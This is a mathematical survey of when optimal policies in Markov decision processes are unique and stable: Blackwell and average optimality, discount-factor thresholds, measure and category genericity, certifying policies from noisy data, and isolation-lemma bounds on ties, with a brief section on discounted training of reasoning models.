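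*Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives a robust MDP with finitely many states and actions but no Blackwell-optimal policy. The paper attributes this failure to values that oscillate as γ approaches 1. The function (1−γ) sin(1/(1−γ)) shows how this can happen, since it changes sign infinitely often before γ reaches 1 and so has no last zero.

They also prove that, when the worst probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of the others, a Blackwell-optimal policy exists if the functions that describe the uncertainty set are simple enough to rule out such oscillations. They argue that virtually every set of this kind used in practice meets this condition. If the uncertainty about different actions in the same state is linked, Blackwell-optimal policies can fail to exist even when the uncertainty set is a polytope.

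### How close to one is close enough?

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest threshold above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. This can be higher than the point after which a given Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, an action has value 1 at every γ and is optimal from γ = 1/2 onwards. Another action also has value 1 at γ = 3/4, so both are optimal there, but it is worse at every other γ above 1/2. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, and solving the problem at that γ could give an action that is not Blackwell-optimal. They note that earlier papers often overlooked the difference between the two thresholds.

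The Blackwell discount factor depends on the reward function. In the stay-or-leave example, it is (x − z)/(y − z) when x is strictly between z and y. Given z and y, the probability that a uniform x puts this factor above a threshold g is (1 − g) times the distance between z and y. That distance averages one third, so the overall probability is (1 − g)/3, which is 1/300 for a threshold of 0.99.

This probability is small when g is close to 1 but never zero, so no threshold below 1 works for almost all reward functions. Almost every reward function has a unique optimal policy for all γ close enough to 1, but how close γ must be depends on the reward function. For example, if x = 0.999, z = 0 and y = 1, staying is optimal at γ = 0.99, and leaving is better only when γ exceeds 0.999.

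#### Bounds for rational rewards

Suppose that all rewards and transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator m, and that the numerators of the rewards are at most R in absolute value. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the Blackwell discount factor is then less than 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2N^(N/2+2) (L+1)^N), N = 2|S| − 1, L = 2|S| R m^(2|S|) 4^|S|.

The last tie and 1 are both roots of the same polynomial, which has whole-number coefficients after multiplication by a suitable power of m. A known positive lower bound on the distance between two different roots of such a polynomial gives η.

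For the rewards 1, 0 and 1.2, we can take m = 5 and R = 6. With two states, N is 3 and L is 240,000, so η is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. The bound guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only if γ is within η of 1, but the optimal policy actually switches at 0.833. The bound is more useful in theory, because the number of digits needed to write down 1 − η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

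The bound applies to reward functions with rational values, which form a null set, so it is not a result about almost all reward functions. It does cover every reward function that a computer stores as finite decimals or fractions. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, point out that the threshold is a discontinuous function of the MDP, which makes it hard to use when the rewards are uncertain. They also cite Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) for further guarantees on the amount of computation needed to find Blackwell-optimal policies.

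#### A common threshold for finitely many problems

Any finite collection of MDPs does have a common threshold below 1, which is the largest of their individual thresholds. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, apply this fact to reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each piece of text the model writes is one step in the MDP, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, two equally accurate models have the same expected total reward, however long their answers are.

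Discounting breaks the tie. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful answers take L steps on average, its discounted reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L − 1))

when γ is close to 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers on average.

If γ is too low, discounting can also favour a shorter answer that is less often correct. In one of their examples, one policy always succeeds but takes three or four steps, while another takes two steps and succeeds with probability p. If p is 0.9 and the first policy needs the fourth step 10% of the time, the first policy has the higher discounted return only when γ exceeds about 0.908.

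Ayoub and colleagues report that, on mathematics benchmarks, discounted training made answers substantially shorter and matched the accuracy of undiscounted training. They gave the discounted runs more attempts per question, so that both methods processed a similar amount of text. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies and concerns the optimum. It doesn't show that training finds a Blackwell-optimal policy, or that the γ in the experiments was above the threshold.

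### Average-optimal policies are often not unique

Another way to avoid choosing a discount factor is to maximise the long-run reward per step. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but the converse is false, because rewards that the agent earns only finitely many times do not affect the long-run average.

Suppose we add a starting state to the stay-or-leave example, with two roads that both lead home. Each road has its own reward, but the agent travels only once. Two policies that differ only in the choice of road have the same long-run reward per step under every reward function, so the average-optimal policy is never unique. With discounting, the road with the higher reward is strictly better at every γ, so the two roads tie only if their rewards are equal.

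Even without the roads, many policies are average optimal when y is greater than x. An agent that leaves home with any positive probability at each step eventually reaches away and earns y per step in the long run, so leaving at once is no better on average than leaving with probability one in a million at each step. An agent that never leaves earns only x per step. The long-run average therefore jumps from x to y as soon as the probability of leaving is positive. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention this kind of discontinuity as a difficulty for gradient-based learning methods.

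Uniqueness holds for almost every reward function if every deterministic policy visits all the states infinitely often. Two different policies then use different actions in some state that both keep visiting, so they differ in how often they take each action in each state in the long run. The long-run reward per step is the dot product of these frequencies with the reward function, so the two policies again tie only if the reward function lies on a hyperplane.

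Claims about what is optimal "at γ = 1" can therefore refer to either Blackwell optimality or average optimality. Turner and colleagues define the set of optimal policies at γ = 1 as the limit of the sets of optimal policies as γ approaches 1. These sets stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, so the limit is the set of Blackwell-optimal policies, which excludes an average-optimal policy that takes the worse road.

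### A unique policy can be unstable

At a fixed γ, a unique optimal policy stays optimal after any small enough change in the reward. This isn't always true of a unique Blackwell-optimal policy.

When x = y = 1 and z = 0, both policies earn 1 per step in the long run, but leaving first loses one unit of reward. Staying is better by exactly 1 at every γ, so it is the unique Blackwell-optimal policy. If y rises to 1.001, leaving gains an extra 0.001 per step forever. This outweighs the one-time loss when γ exceeds about 0.999, so leaving becomes the unique Blackwell-optimal policy. Any increase in y, however small, has the same effect, and a small increase makes the Blackwell discount factor jump from 0 to a number close to 1.

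The formula for the difference in values explains the jump. As γ approaches 1, the term (x − y)/(1−γ) outweighs y − z unless the reward lies exactly on the plane x = y, where y − z determines which policy is better. An arbitrarily small change in the reward can move it off that plane.

This kind of instability affects only a null set of reward functions in any finite MDP with fixed transitions, as the following derivation shows. The difference between two policies' values from a state has an expansion near γ = 1,

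c₋₁/(1−γ) + c₀ + c₁(1−γ) + c₂(1−γ)² + …,

in which every coefficient is a linear function of the reward. Some coefficients may be zero for every reward function, such as c₋₁ when the two policies differ only in their choice of road. Skip these and take the first coefficient that isn't zero for every reward function. It vanishes only on a hyperplane. Off that hyperplane, its sign decides the comparison for γ close to 1, and a small enough change in the reward doesn't change the sign. There are finitely many comparisons, so for almost every reward function, the Blackwell-optimal policy is both unique and stable under small changes in the reward.

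### When can data certify the policy?

The unstable cases matter to a learner that estimates rewards from noisy data. Boone and Tuynman study this problem for communicating MDPs, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The stay-or-leave example isn't communicating, because an agent that leaves home can't return.

The opening example has two states, s₁ and s₂. In s₁ the agent can stay for a reward of 2 or move to s₂ for 0. In s₂ it can stay for 2 + θ or move to s₁ for 3. These are mean rewards, and each observed reward has noise with variance 1. The learner knows everything except θ, which is close to zero.

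One policy settles in s₁ and earns 2 per step in the long run, and the other settles in s₂ and earns 2 + θ. Settling in s₁ is better if θ is negative, and settling in s₂ is better if θ is positive. If θ is zero, the long-run rewards are equal, but settling in s₁ is still strictly better because moving from s₂ to s₁ earns 3, while moving from s₁ to s₂ earns 0.

So at θ = 0 there is a unique Blackwell-optimal policy, but it cannot be certified from any finite amount of data. After n observations of the unknown reward, the typical error in the estimate of θ is 1/√n. With ten thousand observations the error is about 0.01, so the data are still compatible with many small positive values of θ, for which the other policy is optimal. More data narrow the range of compatible values, but it always includes some positive ones.

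#### Guessing correctly without knowing it

A learner can still settle on the right policy eventually. Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm that treats long-run rewards as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance, and breaks these ties by comparing the rewards along the way. The tolerance at step t is t^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than the estimation error. If θ is zero, the estimated difference is eventually almost certain to be within the tolerance, and the algorithm picks s₁. If θ isn't zero, the tolerance eventually falls below |θ|, and the algorithm picks the policy with the higher long-run reward. For θ = 0.01, the tolerance doesn't fall to 0.01 until step 100 million.

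The probability of a wrong recommendation tends to zero in every communicating MDP, but the learner may never be able to stop with a chosen level of confidence that its current recommendation is correct.

#### The exact condition

Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can stop in finite time exactly when the MDP has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. This notion is weaker than Blackwell optimality. It uses a policy's bias, which is the total amount by which its rewards from a given starting state exceed its long-run average. For a policy with long-run reward g from every state and bias b, define the gap of action a in state s as

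g + b(s) − r(s, a) − (the expected b of the next state).

Such a policy is Bellman-optimal if none of its gaps is negative.

In the example with θ = 0, the policy that settles in s₁ has bias 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. The gap for moving away from s₁ is 2 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 1, and the gap for staying in s₂ is 2 + 1 − 2 − 1 = 0. The policy that settles in s₂ has bias −2 in s₁ and 0 in s₂. Its gap for staying in s₁ is 0, and its gap for moving away from s₂ is 1. So both policies are Bellman-optimal, although only one is Blackwell-optimal.

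If an MDP has several Bellman-optimal policies, there can be more than one that an arbitrarily small change to the MDP would make the only average-optimal policy, with a different change for each. To make one of these policies the only optimal one, Boone and Tuynman first lower the reward of every action it doesn't take. They then add a small probability of jumping to any state, so that choices in rarely visited states affect the long-run average, and adjust the rewards to compensate. The resulting MDPs have no optimal policy in common, and data from the original MDP can't rule all of them out.

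If the Bellman-optimal policy is unique, it remains the unique Bellman-optimal policy throughout a small neighbourhood of the MDP, and it is also the unique Blackwell-optimal policy. The learner can stop once its data have narrowed the possible MDPs to that neighbourhood.

The condition is the same whether the learner wants an average-optimal policy or a Blackwell-optimal one. At θ = 0, both policies in the example are average-optimal, but the learner can't certify either, because each stops being average-optimal after a small change in θ in one direction. The theorem extends work by Boone and Gaujal (2023), who showed that, with deterministic transitions, a learner can certify a Blackwell-optimal policy only if there is a unique bias-optimal policy, meaning one with the highest bias among the average-optimal policies.

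#### How rare are the failures?

Boone and Tuynman don't say in their main text how rare it is for an MDP to have several Bellman-optimal policies. For fixed transitions in a communicating MDP, we can derive the answer from their lemmas using unichain policies, under which the process ends up circulating among the same set of states wherever it starts.

Suppose that a reward function has more than one Bellman-optimal policy. One lemma guarantees that at least two of them are unichain, so let π be one of these. By another lemma, if every action that π doesn't take had a strictly positive gap, π would be the only Bellman-optimal policy. So some action a that π doesn't take in some state s has a gap of exactly zero, which means that

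r(s, a) = g + b(s) − (the expected b of the next state after a).

The long-run reward g and the bias b of π are linear functions of the rewards for the actions that π takes. Since π never takes a in s, g and b don't depend on r(s, a), so the equation puts the reward function on a hyperplane. There are finitely many choices of π, s and a, so there are finitely many hyperplanes. In the two-state example, one of them is given by θ = 0, where staying in s₁ earns the same as staying in s₂.

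The set of reward functions with more than one Bellman-optimal policy therefore has measure zero and is nowhere dense. For almost every reward function in a communicating MDP, a learner can certify the Blackwell-optimal policy in finite time, even if it must also estimate the transitions.

No fixed amount of data is enough to do this for almost all reward functions. In Boone and Tuynman's stopping rule, the size of the safe neighbourhood is proportional to the smallest gap when that gap is small, and the estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to each state-action pair. A gap half as large therefore requires about four times as many visits. Reward functions with gaps below any given size have positive volume, so a result for almost all reward functions has to cover them.

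## Which uniqueness results rest on measure, which on category, and which on both?

The theorems so far vary the reward and keep the transitions fixed. Their exceptional rewards lie on finitely many hyperplanes, so they have measure zero and are also meager, even where the proof mentions only measure, as in the lemma of Turner and colleagues.

Other uniqueness theorems cover different settings. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* varies the transitions. *Generic uniqueness of the bias vector of mean payoff zero-sum games* (Akian, Gaubert and Hochart, 2014) varies the payments in two-player games. *Uniqueness and Stability of Optimal Policies of Finite State Markov Decision Processes* (Leizarowitz and Zaslavski, 2007) allows infinitely many actions. *Uniqueness of Optimal Policies as a Generic Property* (Ortega-Gutiérrez, Montes-de-Oca and Lemus-Rodríguez,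 2016) also allows infinitely many states.

The last two columns of the table give what is true of the exceptions, even where the authors prove only part of it.

| Result | What varies | What is fixed | Exceptional set | Null? | Nowhere dense, meagre or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique optimal policy at one γ | State-action reward | Transitions, γ | In finitely many hyperplanes | Yes | Nowhere dense |
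| Unique best visit distribution from a state (Turner and colleagues) | State reward | Transitions, γ | In finitely many hyperplanes | Yes | Nowhere dense |
| Unique Blackwell-optimal policy | State-action reward | Transitions | In finitely many hyperplanes | Yes | Nowhere dense |
| No tie at any γ | State-action reward | Transitions | Can contain a ball | Not in general | Neither in general |
| Unique optimal policy (*Calculating Mutual Information*) | Transitions | Non-constant state reward, γ | Zeros of finitely many analytic functions | Yes | Nowhere dense |
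| Unique bias vector, up to a constant (Akian and colleagues) | Payments | Transitions | In finitely many hyperplanes | Yes | Nowhere dense |
| Essentially unique, stable optimal actions (Leizarowitz and Zaslavski) | The MDP, within the "unicost" class | Finite states, compact action sets | Countable union of nowhere dense sets | No standard volume | Meagre |
| Unique optimal policy after a small change in cost (Ortega-Gutiérrez and colleagues) | Costs | Transitions, γ | Contains no ball | Not shown | Not shown |

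"No tie at any γ" is there for contrast, since a third of reward functions in the stay-or-leave example are exceptions to it.

For state-only rewards, the reward functions for which non-equivalent actions tie at infinitely many discount factors γ form a nowhere dense set. The earlier argument showed only that this set is null and meagre, because it used a countable union of null sets made up of hyperplanes, one null set for each rational γ, and such a union may be dense. The stronger result holds because, if non-equivalent actions tie at infinitely many γ, two policies that differ only in that choice have equal values at infinitely many γ, and therefore at every γ. Their values are then equal at γ = ½, which puts the reward function on one of finitely many hyperplanes.

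### Varying the transitions

In the mutual-information paper, the reward function assigns a number to each of n states, and these numbers are not all equal. An environment is a list of transition probabilities for those states and m actions. Each state-action pair has n probabilities that add up to 1, so n − 1 numbers specify them. The environments therefore fill a region with nm(n−1) dimensions, which is 360 for ten states and four actions.

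A fixed policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities, as it is in γ. The denominator is never zero because γ is less than 1, so the value is real analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Its zeros therefore form a null set unless it is zero everywhere.

So for each pair of policies, we only need to find one environment in which they earn different amounts. Suppose π and ρ take different actions in state s. Let every action in every state lead to a uniformly random next state, except that π's action in s always leads to the state with the highest reward. Then π visits that state more often than ρ and earns more. The two policies therefore tie only on a null set of environments. Since there are finitely many pairs, almost every environment has a unique optimal policy.

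The paper claims only that the exceptions are null, but they are also nowhere dense. The difference between two policies' values is continuous, so its zeros form a closed set, and a closed null set contains no ball. In the discounted case one can also multiply out the denominators, which leaves a polynomial equation. The exceptions can be curved, but they are just as negligible as hyperplanes. (The rank conditions for recovering a reward from behaviour work the same way, because they fail only where certain determinants vanish.)

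"Almost every environment" leaves out any environment in which some transition has probability zero, because these lie on the boundary of the region, and the boundary is null. In almost every environment, the agent can reach every state and no two actions are exact duplicates, so some exceptions that mattered earlier disappear. But many of the environments that people write down lie on the boundary, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular one of these. The stay-or-leave example is on the boundary because an agent that leaves home can never return, and so is a maze with solid walls.

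#### What the optimal policy reveals

The paper uses uniqueness to calculate how much information an optimal policy gives about its environment. Suppose that, in every state, we swap the transition probabilities of the actions taken by two policies, π and ρ. Then ρ earns what π earned before, so an environment in which π was optimal becomes one in which ρ is optimal. Swapping coordinates doesn't change volume, so each of the mⁿ deterministic policies is optimal in the same share of environments, 1/mⁿ.

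Suppose an observer knows the reward and starts with a uniform distribution over environments. Learning the optimal policy rules out all but a 1/mⁿ share of them. Each halving of the possibilities is worth one bit, so the policy conveys

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

With ten states and four actions, the policy conveys 20 bits about an environment that takes 360 numbers to describe. The same formula holds for any prior with a density that doesn't change when the actions are relabeled. For other priors with a density, the policy conveys at most n log₂ m bits on average.

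This calculation needs the measure result. Environments with several optimal policies don't affect the average if they have probability zero, but they could if they were merely nowhere dense, because a nowhere dense set can have 99% of the volume.

The shares are equal because the transitions vary. When the transitions are fixed and the reward varies, this swap cannot be made, and some policies may be optimal for many more reward functions than others.

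### Varying the payments in a game

Akian and colleagues study games between two players, MIN and MAX. At each step, MIN chooses an action, MAX sees it and responds, and MIN pays MAX an amount that depends on the state and both actions. The transition probabilities are fixed, and there are finitely many states and actions. If MIN never has a choice, the game is an MDP in which MAX tries to maximize the long-run average reward.

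They consider games in which the long-run payment per step is the same from every starting state, whatever the payments are. With one player, every communicating MDP has this property. There is then a number λ and a list u, with one entry per state, such that

λ + u(s) = the largest value of r(s, a) + (the expected u of the next state) over the actions a.

This is the one-player version. With two players, the right-hand side is a minimum over MIN's actions of a maximum over MAX's. The number λ is the long-run payment per step, and u is the bias vector, which gives each state's relative long-run advantage. The equation still holds if we add the same constant to every entry of u, so u can be unique only up to an additive constant.

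Boone and Tuynman's two-state example shows how this can fail. Staying earns 2 in s₁ and 2 + θ in s₂, and moving earns 0 from s₁ and 3 from s₂. Only the difference d = u(s₂) − u(s₁) matters, and solving the equation gives:

| θ | Long-run reward λ | Solutions for d |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2 | 1 |
| Zero | 2 | Every number from 1 to 2 |
| Positive | 2 + θ | 2 + θ |

At θ = 0, the two Bellman-optimal policies have biases that correspond to d = 1 and d = 2. A small change in θ in either direction leaves only one solution.

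Akian and colleagues prove that the bias vector is typically unique. The payments for which it is not unique lie in finitely many subspaces of lower dimension than the whole space, so the set of these payments has measure zero and is nowhere dense.

*Generic Uniqueness of the Bias Vector of Finite Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Akian, Gaubert and Hochart, 2017) proves a stronger version that keeps the original payments fixed and varies only an added amount g(s) that depends on the state. For any original payments, the bias vector is unique for almost every g. If the original payments are all zero, this is a theorem about state-only rewards. A duplicate "stay" action makes the optimal policy non-unique under some state-only rewards, but it doesn't affect the equation for u, so the bias vector can still be unique.

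#### Why the exceptions lie on hyperplanes

With one player, each deterministic policy has one or more long-run distributions over states, and λ is the highest average reward under any of these distributions. Adding g to the rewards changes the average under a distribution m by m·g. So λ is the maximum of finitely many affine functions of g, and its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

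Within a piece, only one long-run distribution is optimal, because the distribution's entries are the slopes of the piece. Akian and colleagues show that the bias vector is then unique up to a constant, so all exceptions lie on the creases, which are contained in finitely many hyperplanes. In the two-state example with θ = 0, if g is added to the reward only in s₂, the agent can average 2 by staying in s₁, 2 + g by staying in s₂, or 1.5 + g/2 by alternating. The maximum of these averages has a single crease, at g = 0.

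With two players, fixing a policy for MIN leaves a one-player problem for MAX. We remove the creases for each of MIN's finitely many policies. Any bias vector of the game also solves one of these one-player problems, so only finitely many candidates remain, up to a constant. The paper also proves that the set of bias vectors is connected. Since a finite connected set has only one point, the bias vector is unique up to a constant.

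#### What this gives for one player

The theorem guarantees unique relative values for the states, which is weaker than guaranteeing a unique optimal policy. In a two-state example from Akian and colleagues, the agent in state 1 can stay or move to either state with equal probability, and earns 0 either way. In state 2 it can make the same random move for 0 or stay for −3. The bias vector is zero in both states and is unique up to a constant, but both actions are optimal in state 1. Two long-run distributions are also optimal, one that is always in state 1 and one that is half in each state. So a single optimal distribution is sufficient but not necessary for a unique bias vector.

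Removing ties between actions as well generally requires varying the rewards of individual actions, as in the earlier argument about Bellman-optimal policies for communicating MDPs.

A unique bias vector helps with computing a solution because Hoffman and Karp's policy iteration can cycle forever without one. The algorithm solves for the bias vector under MIN's current policy, uses it to improve the policy, and repeats. Akian and colleagues show that the algorithm stops for all payments off the creases, provided that each of MIN's policies leaves a one-player problem in which the long-run payment never depends on the starting state.

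They also give an explicit way to avoid the creases: add ε to the payments in state 1, ε² in state 2, and so on up to εⁿ in state n. At most n values of ε put these amounts on a given hyperplane, because those values are roots of a polynomial of degree at most n. There are finitely many hyperplanes, so every small enough positive ε avoids them all. If ε is small enough, the policy that the algorithm finds for MIN is also optimal in the original game. Having this explicit change is more useful than knowing that a random one would work with probability one.

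The 2014 paper notes that these techniques depend on having finitely many actions.

### Infinitely many actions

Leizarowitz and Zaslavski use finitely many states but let the agent choose from a compact set of actions, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. The agent minimises its long-run cost per step. They study "unicost" MDPs, in which the equation for λ and u has a solution when costs replace rewards and a minimum replaces the maximum. These include all weakly communicating MDPs, which have a set of states where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, and possibly other states that it visits only finitely often under every policy.

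They put a complete metric on the set of unicost MDPs and prove that the MDPs with essentially unique and stable optimal actions contain a countable intersection of open dense sets. This property is therefore generic in Baire's sense.

#### Why the metric has to be complete

A metric space is complete if every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space. Without completeness, a countable intersection of open dense sets can be empty. In the rational numbers, for example, removing any one number leaves an open dense set. There are countably many such sets, one for each rational number, and their intersection is empty. Baire's theorem rules this out in a complete space.

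The unicost MDPs are not complete under one natural-looking metric, which defines the distance between two MDPs as the largest difference between their costs or transition probabilities. Take two states with costs 0 and 1 and a single action, which switches states with probability 1/k and otherwise stays in the same state. For every k, the long-run cost per step is ½ from either state. As k grows, these MDPs approach one that never switches states. Its long-run cost per step is 0 from one state and 1 from the other, so no single λ equals both and the limit is not unicost. A complete metric on all unicost MDPs must therefore differ from this one if the transitions can vary.

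If the transitions are fixed and every continuous cost function gives a unicost MDP, the largest difference between two cost functions is a complete metric, because a uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous.

#### Where the countable intersection comes from

The simplest case has one state, actions a from 0 to 1, and a continuous cost function c(a). An action is optimal if it minimizes c. With finitely many actions, we could ensure a unique optimum by excluding the hyperplane c(a) = c(b) for each pair of distinct actions. Here there are uncountably many pairs, and the union of that many hyperplanes need not be small.

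We can instead approach uniqueness in steps. For each whole number k, let U_k be the set of cost functions whose lowest points all lie within an interval shorter than 1/k.

- U_k is open. Outside a slightly larger open interval, still shorter than 1/k, the cost exceeds its minimum by at least some δ > 0. If we change the cost by less than δ/2 everywhere, all the lowest points stay inside that interval.
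- U_k is dense. We can pick a lowest point a₀ of any cost function and add ε|a − a₀|, which makes a₀ the only lowest point, however small ε is.

A cost function has a unique optimal action exactly when it belongs to every U_k, so the set of such functions is a countable intersection of open dense sets.

The cost functions with a unique minimizer do not form an open set. Given any cost function c and any ε > 0, we can raise every value of c below min c + ε to min c + ε. This changes c by at most ε and makes infinitely many actions tie for the minimum. The cost functions without a unique minimizer are therefore dense, although they are meagre. They could not be dense if finitely many hyperplanes contained them.

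Stability also has to mean something weaker when there is a continuum of actions. *Robust optimal strategies in Markov decision problems* (Oren and Solan, 2014) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, an optimal strategy stays optimal in all nearby problems if and only if it is the only optimal strategy. This equivalence can fail with a continuum of actions. The cost (a − ½)² is lowest only at a = ½, but adding a small linear term ηa moves the lowest point to ½ − η/2. The most we can expect is that a small change in the cost moves the optimal action only slightly.

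Ortega-Gutiérrez and colleagues study discounted MDPs that can have infinitely many states, and use the same kind of perturbation as in the density step. They take an optimal policy and add to the cost ε times the distance between the chosen action and the one the policy prescribes, which makes that policy the only optimal one. Although their title has the word "generic", they say in their closing remarks that they have shown only density and are still working on genericity. Density alone is weak evidence that uniqueness is typical, because the cost functions with ties are also dense in the one-state example.

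#### Why the theorem assigns no probability

A residual set can have a probability below 1% even in finite dimensions. The infinite-dimensional space of continuous cost functions has no standard volume. A ball of radius 1 in this space contains infinitely many disjoint balls of radius 1/5, for example around spikes of height ½ over separate intervals. If shifting a set didn't change its volume and the large ball had finite volume, the small balls would all have the same volume, which would have to be zero. Countably many such balls cover the whole space, so everything would have volume zero.

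A probability requires a distribution over cost functions. Suppose a designer picks a random tolerance and assigns zero cost to actions within that tolerance of a target. Many actions are then optimal for every draw, even though such cost functions form a meagre set.

Suppose we add ηa to any cost function c, where a is the action and η is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For each action, the total cost is a straight line in η with slope a. The lowest total cost is the minimum of these lines, so it is a concave function of η and has at most countably many kinks. If two actions tie for lowest, two lines with different slopes meet there and produce a kink. So the optimal action is unique with probability one, whatever c is. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke call a property *prevalent* if, roughly speaking, some fixed kind of random perturbation produces it with probability one from every starting point. In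 this example uniqueness is both prevalent and generic, but prevalence needed a separate proof.

The dimension of the space of problems matters more here than the number of actions. In the theorems above with finitely many actions, the exceptions satisfy one of finitely many polynomial or analytic equations, so they are small in both measure and category. The same can happen with infinitely many actions if a few parameters describe the costs. Suppose that c(a) = pa + qa² for a from 0 to 1, and that only p and q vary. If q is positive, the cost has a single lowest point. If q is negative, the lowest point is at 0 or 1, and the two tie only when p = −q. If q is zero, there is a tie only when p is also zero. The exceptions form half of a line in the plane of all (p, q), so they are null and nowhere dense.

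## How close to a tie are typical rewards, and the rewards that people write down?

Ties have probability zero under any absolutely continuous distribution over reward functions, but near-ties can still be common. The gap in a state is the Q\* of the best action minus the Q\* of the second best. A reward function has a unique optimal policy if the gap is positive in every state, even if it is only 10⁻⁹.

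### Near-ties are common

Suppose a state has k actions, their rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, and the choice of action doesn't affect what happens next. The top two rewards differ by more than ε if one action earns some amount x and the other k − 1 all earn less than x − ε. Any of the k actions can be the best one, so the probability is

k × ∫ (x − ε)^(k−1) dx, with x running from ε to 1, which equals (1 − ε)^k.

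With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this is about 37%, so the top two actions are within 0.01 of each other in almost two thirds of draws.

Having many states has the same effect. Take 100 states with two actions each, and again let the transitions not depend on the action. The gap in each state is then the difference between its two rewards. One gap exceeds 0.01 with probability 0.99², or 98%, but all 100 do so with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In problems of this kind, only the total number of state-action pairs matters:

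| State-action pairs | All gaps above 0.01 | All gaps above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 14% |

The smallest gap among 200 pairs averages 1/201, or about 0.005, which is tiny compared with the values themselves, which can be as high as 100 when γ = 0.99. An agent that takes the second-best action once loses only that gap in value. Near-ties therefore hardly affect how well the agent does, but they make it harder to predict which action is optimal.

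*Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) studies this for value iteration, which computes Q\* by repeatedly applying its equations to a first guess. Once all errors are below half the smallest gap, the action that looks best is optimal, even if the values are still wrong. Errors that are the same for every action in every state don't matter, because they don't change how actions compare. Lee ignores exact ties and measures the gap between the optimal actions and the best non-optimal one, so the result also covers reward functions with several optimal policies.

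With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and initial values of zero, the standard error bound guarantees the right actions after 986 rounds if the gap is 0.01, and after 1,215 rounds if it is 0.001. A computer that knows the rewards and transitions can therefore handle a smaller gap with little extra computation, unlike a learner that has to estimate them from noisy data.

### Rewards with finitely many levels

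People usually write rewards as round numbers. Such rewards can tie with positive probability, and we can bound that probability by varying one reward at a time.

Pick a state s and an action a, and fix every reward except r(s, a). Now compare two values from s:

- The best value among policies that don't take a in s doesn't depend on r(s, a).
- The best value among policies that take a in s rises strictly with r(s, a), because each of them earns that reward at step 0.

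The two values are therefore equal for at most one choice of r(s, a). That choice, the threshold, depends only on the other rewards. If a ties with another action for best in s, then r(s, a) equals its threshold.

Suppose each reward is an independent uniform draw from N equally spaced levels. Each reward hits its threshold with probability at most 1/N, so adding over all pairs gives

probability of a tie ≤ (states × actions)/N.

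A tie involves at least two actions, so we can leave one action per state out of the count. For a single state with two actions, the bound is then 1/N, the exact probability that the two rewards are equal.

An MDP with 500 states and two actions in each has 1,000 state-action pairs. With N = 1,000,000 levels, the simple bound puts the probability of a tie at no more than 0.1%, even though there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ deterministic policies. With N = 2, the bound is 500, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. In that case, if the transitions don't depend on the action, each state has a tie with probability one half, and the probability of no tie anywhere is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

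Ties can be less likely than that even with only two reward levels. In the stay-or-leave example with rewards of 0 or 1, staying and leaving tie only if x, y and z are all equal, which happens in two of the eight cases.

### The isolation lemma

This bound is closely related to a result in computer science called the isolation lemma, which Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani proved in 1987. The lemma starts with n elements and any collection of sets made from them. Each element gets a random whole-number weight from 1 to m, and a set's weight is the sum of its elements' weights. With probability at least 1 − n/m, exactly one set in the collection has the lowest weight.

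Rao (2011), in *Isolation Lemma and Polynomial Based Constructions*, proves the lemma with the same kind of threshold. For each element x, with the other weights fixed, the lightest set containing x and the lightest set without x weigh the same at only one value of x's weight, which is its threshold. If two different sets tie for lightest, some element belongs to one and not the other, so its weight is at its threshold. In an MDP, rewards correspond to weights and policies to sets. The threshold argument still works there, but the lemma doesn't apply directly, because a policy's value multiplies each reward by a discounted number of visits, while a set's weight counts each element once.

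The bound doesn't depend on the number of competing sets. Friedlander (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*, gives the example of matching n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost. With 100 workers, there are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ assignments but only 10,000 costs. If the costs are random whole numbers from 1 to 20,000, the cheapest assignment is unique with probability at least one half.

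#### A sharper bound

*A simple proof of the Isolation Lemma* (Ta-Shma, 2015) improves the probability to (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, which is positive even when m is smaller than n. *New proof of the Isolation Lemma* (Jukna, 2015) also gives the version for the heaviest set. If all weights are at most m − 1, we can choose one of the heaviest sets and make it the only heaviest one by raising the weight of each of its elements by 1. This step is reversible because the new weights identify the chosen set. So at least (m−1)ⁿ of the mⁿ possible weightings have a unique heaviest set.

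The same argument works in an MDP. Start with rewards below the top level, choose an optimal policy, and raise the reward for each action it takes by one level. As Batra showed with the bonus ε, every other action becomes worse by that amount relative to the chosen policy. The policy is then the only optimal one, and again the step is reversible. The probability of no tie is therefore at least

(1 − 1/N)^(states × actions).

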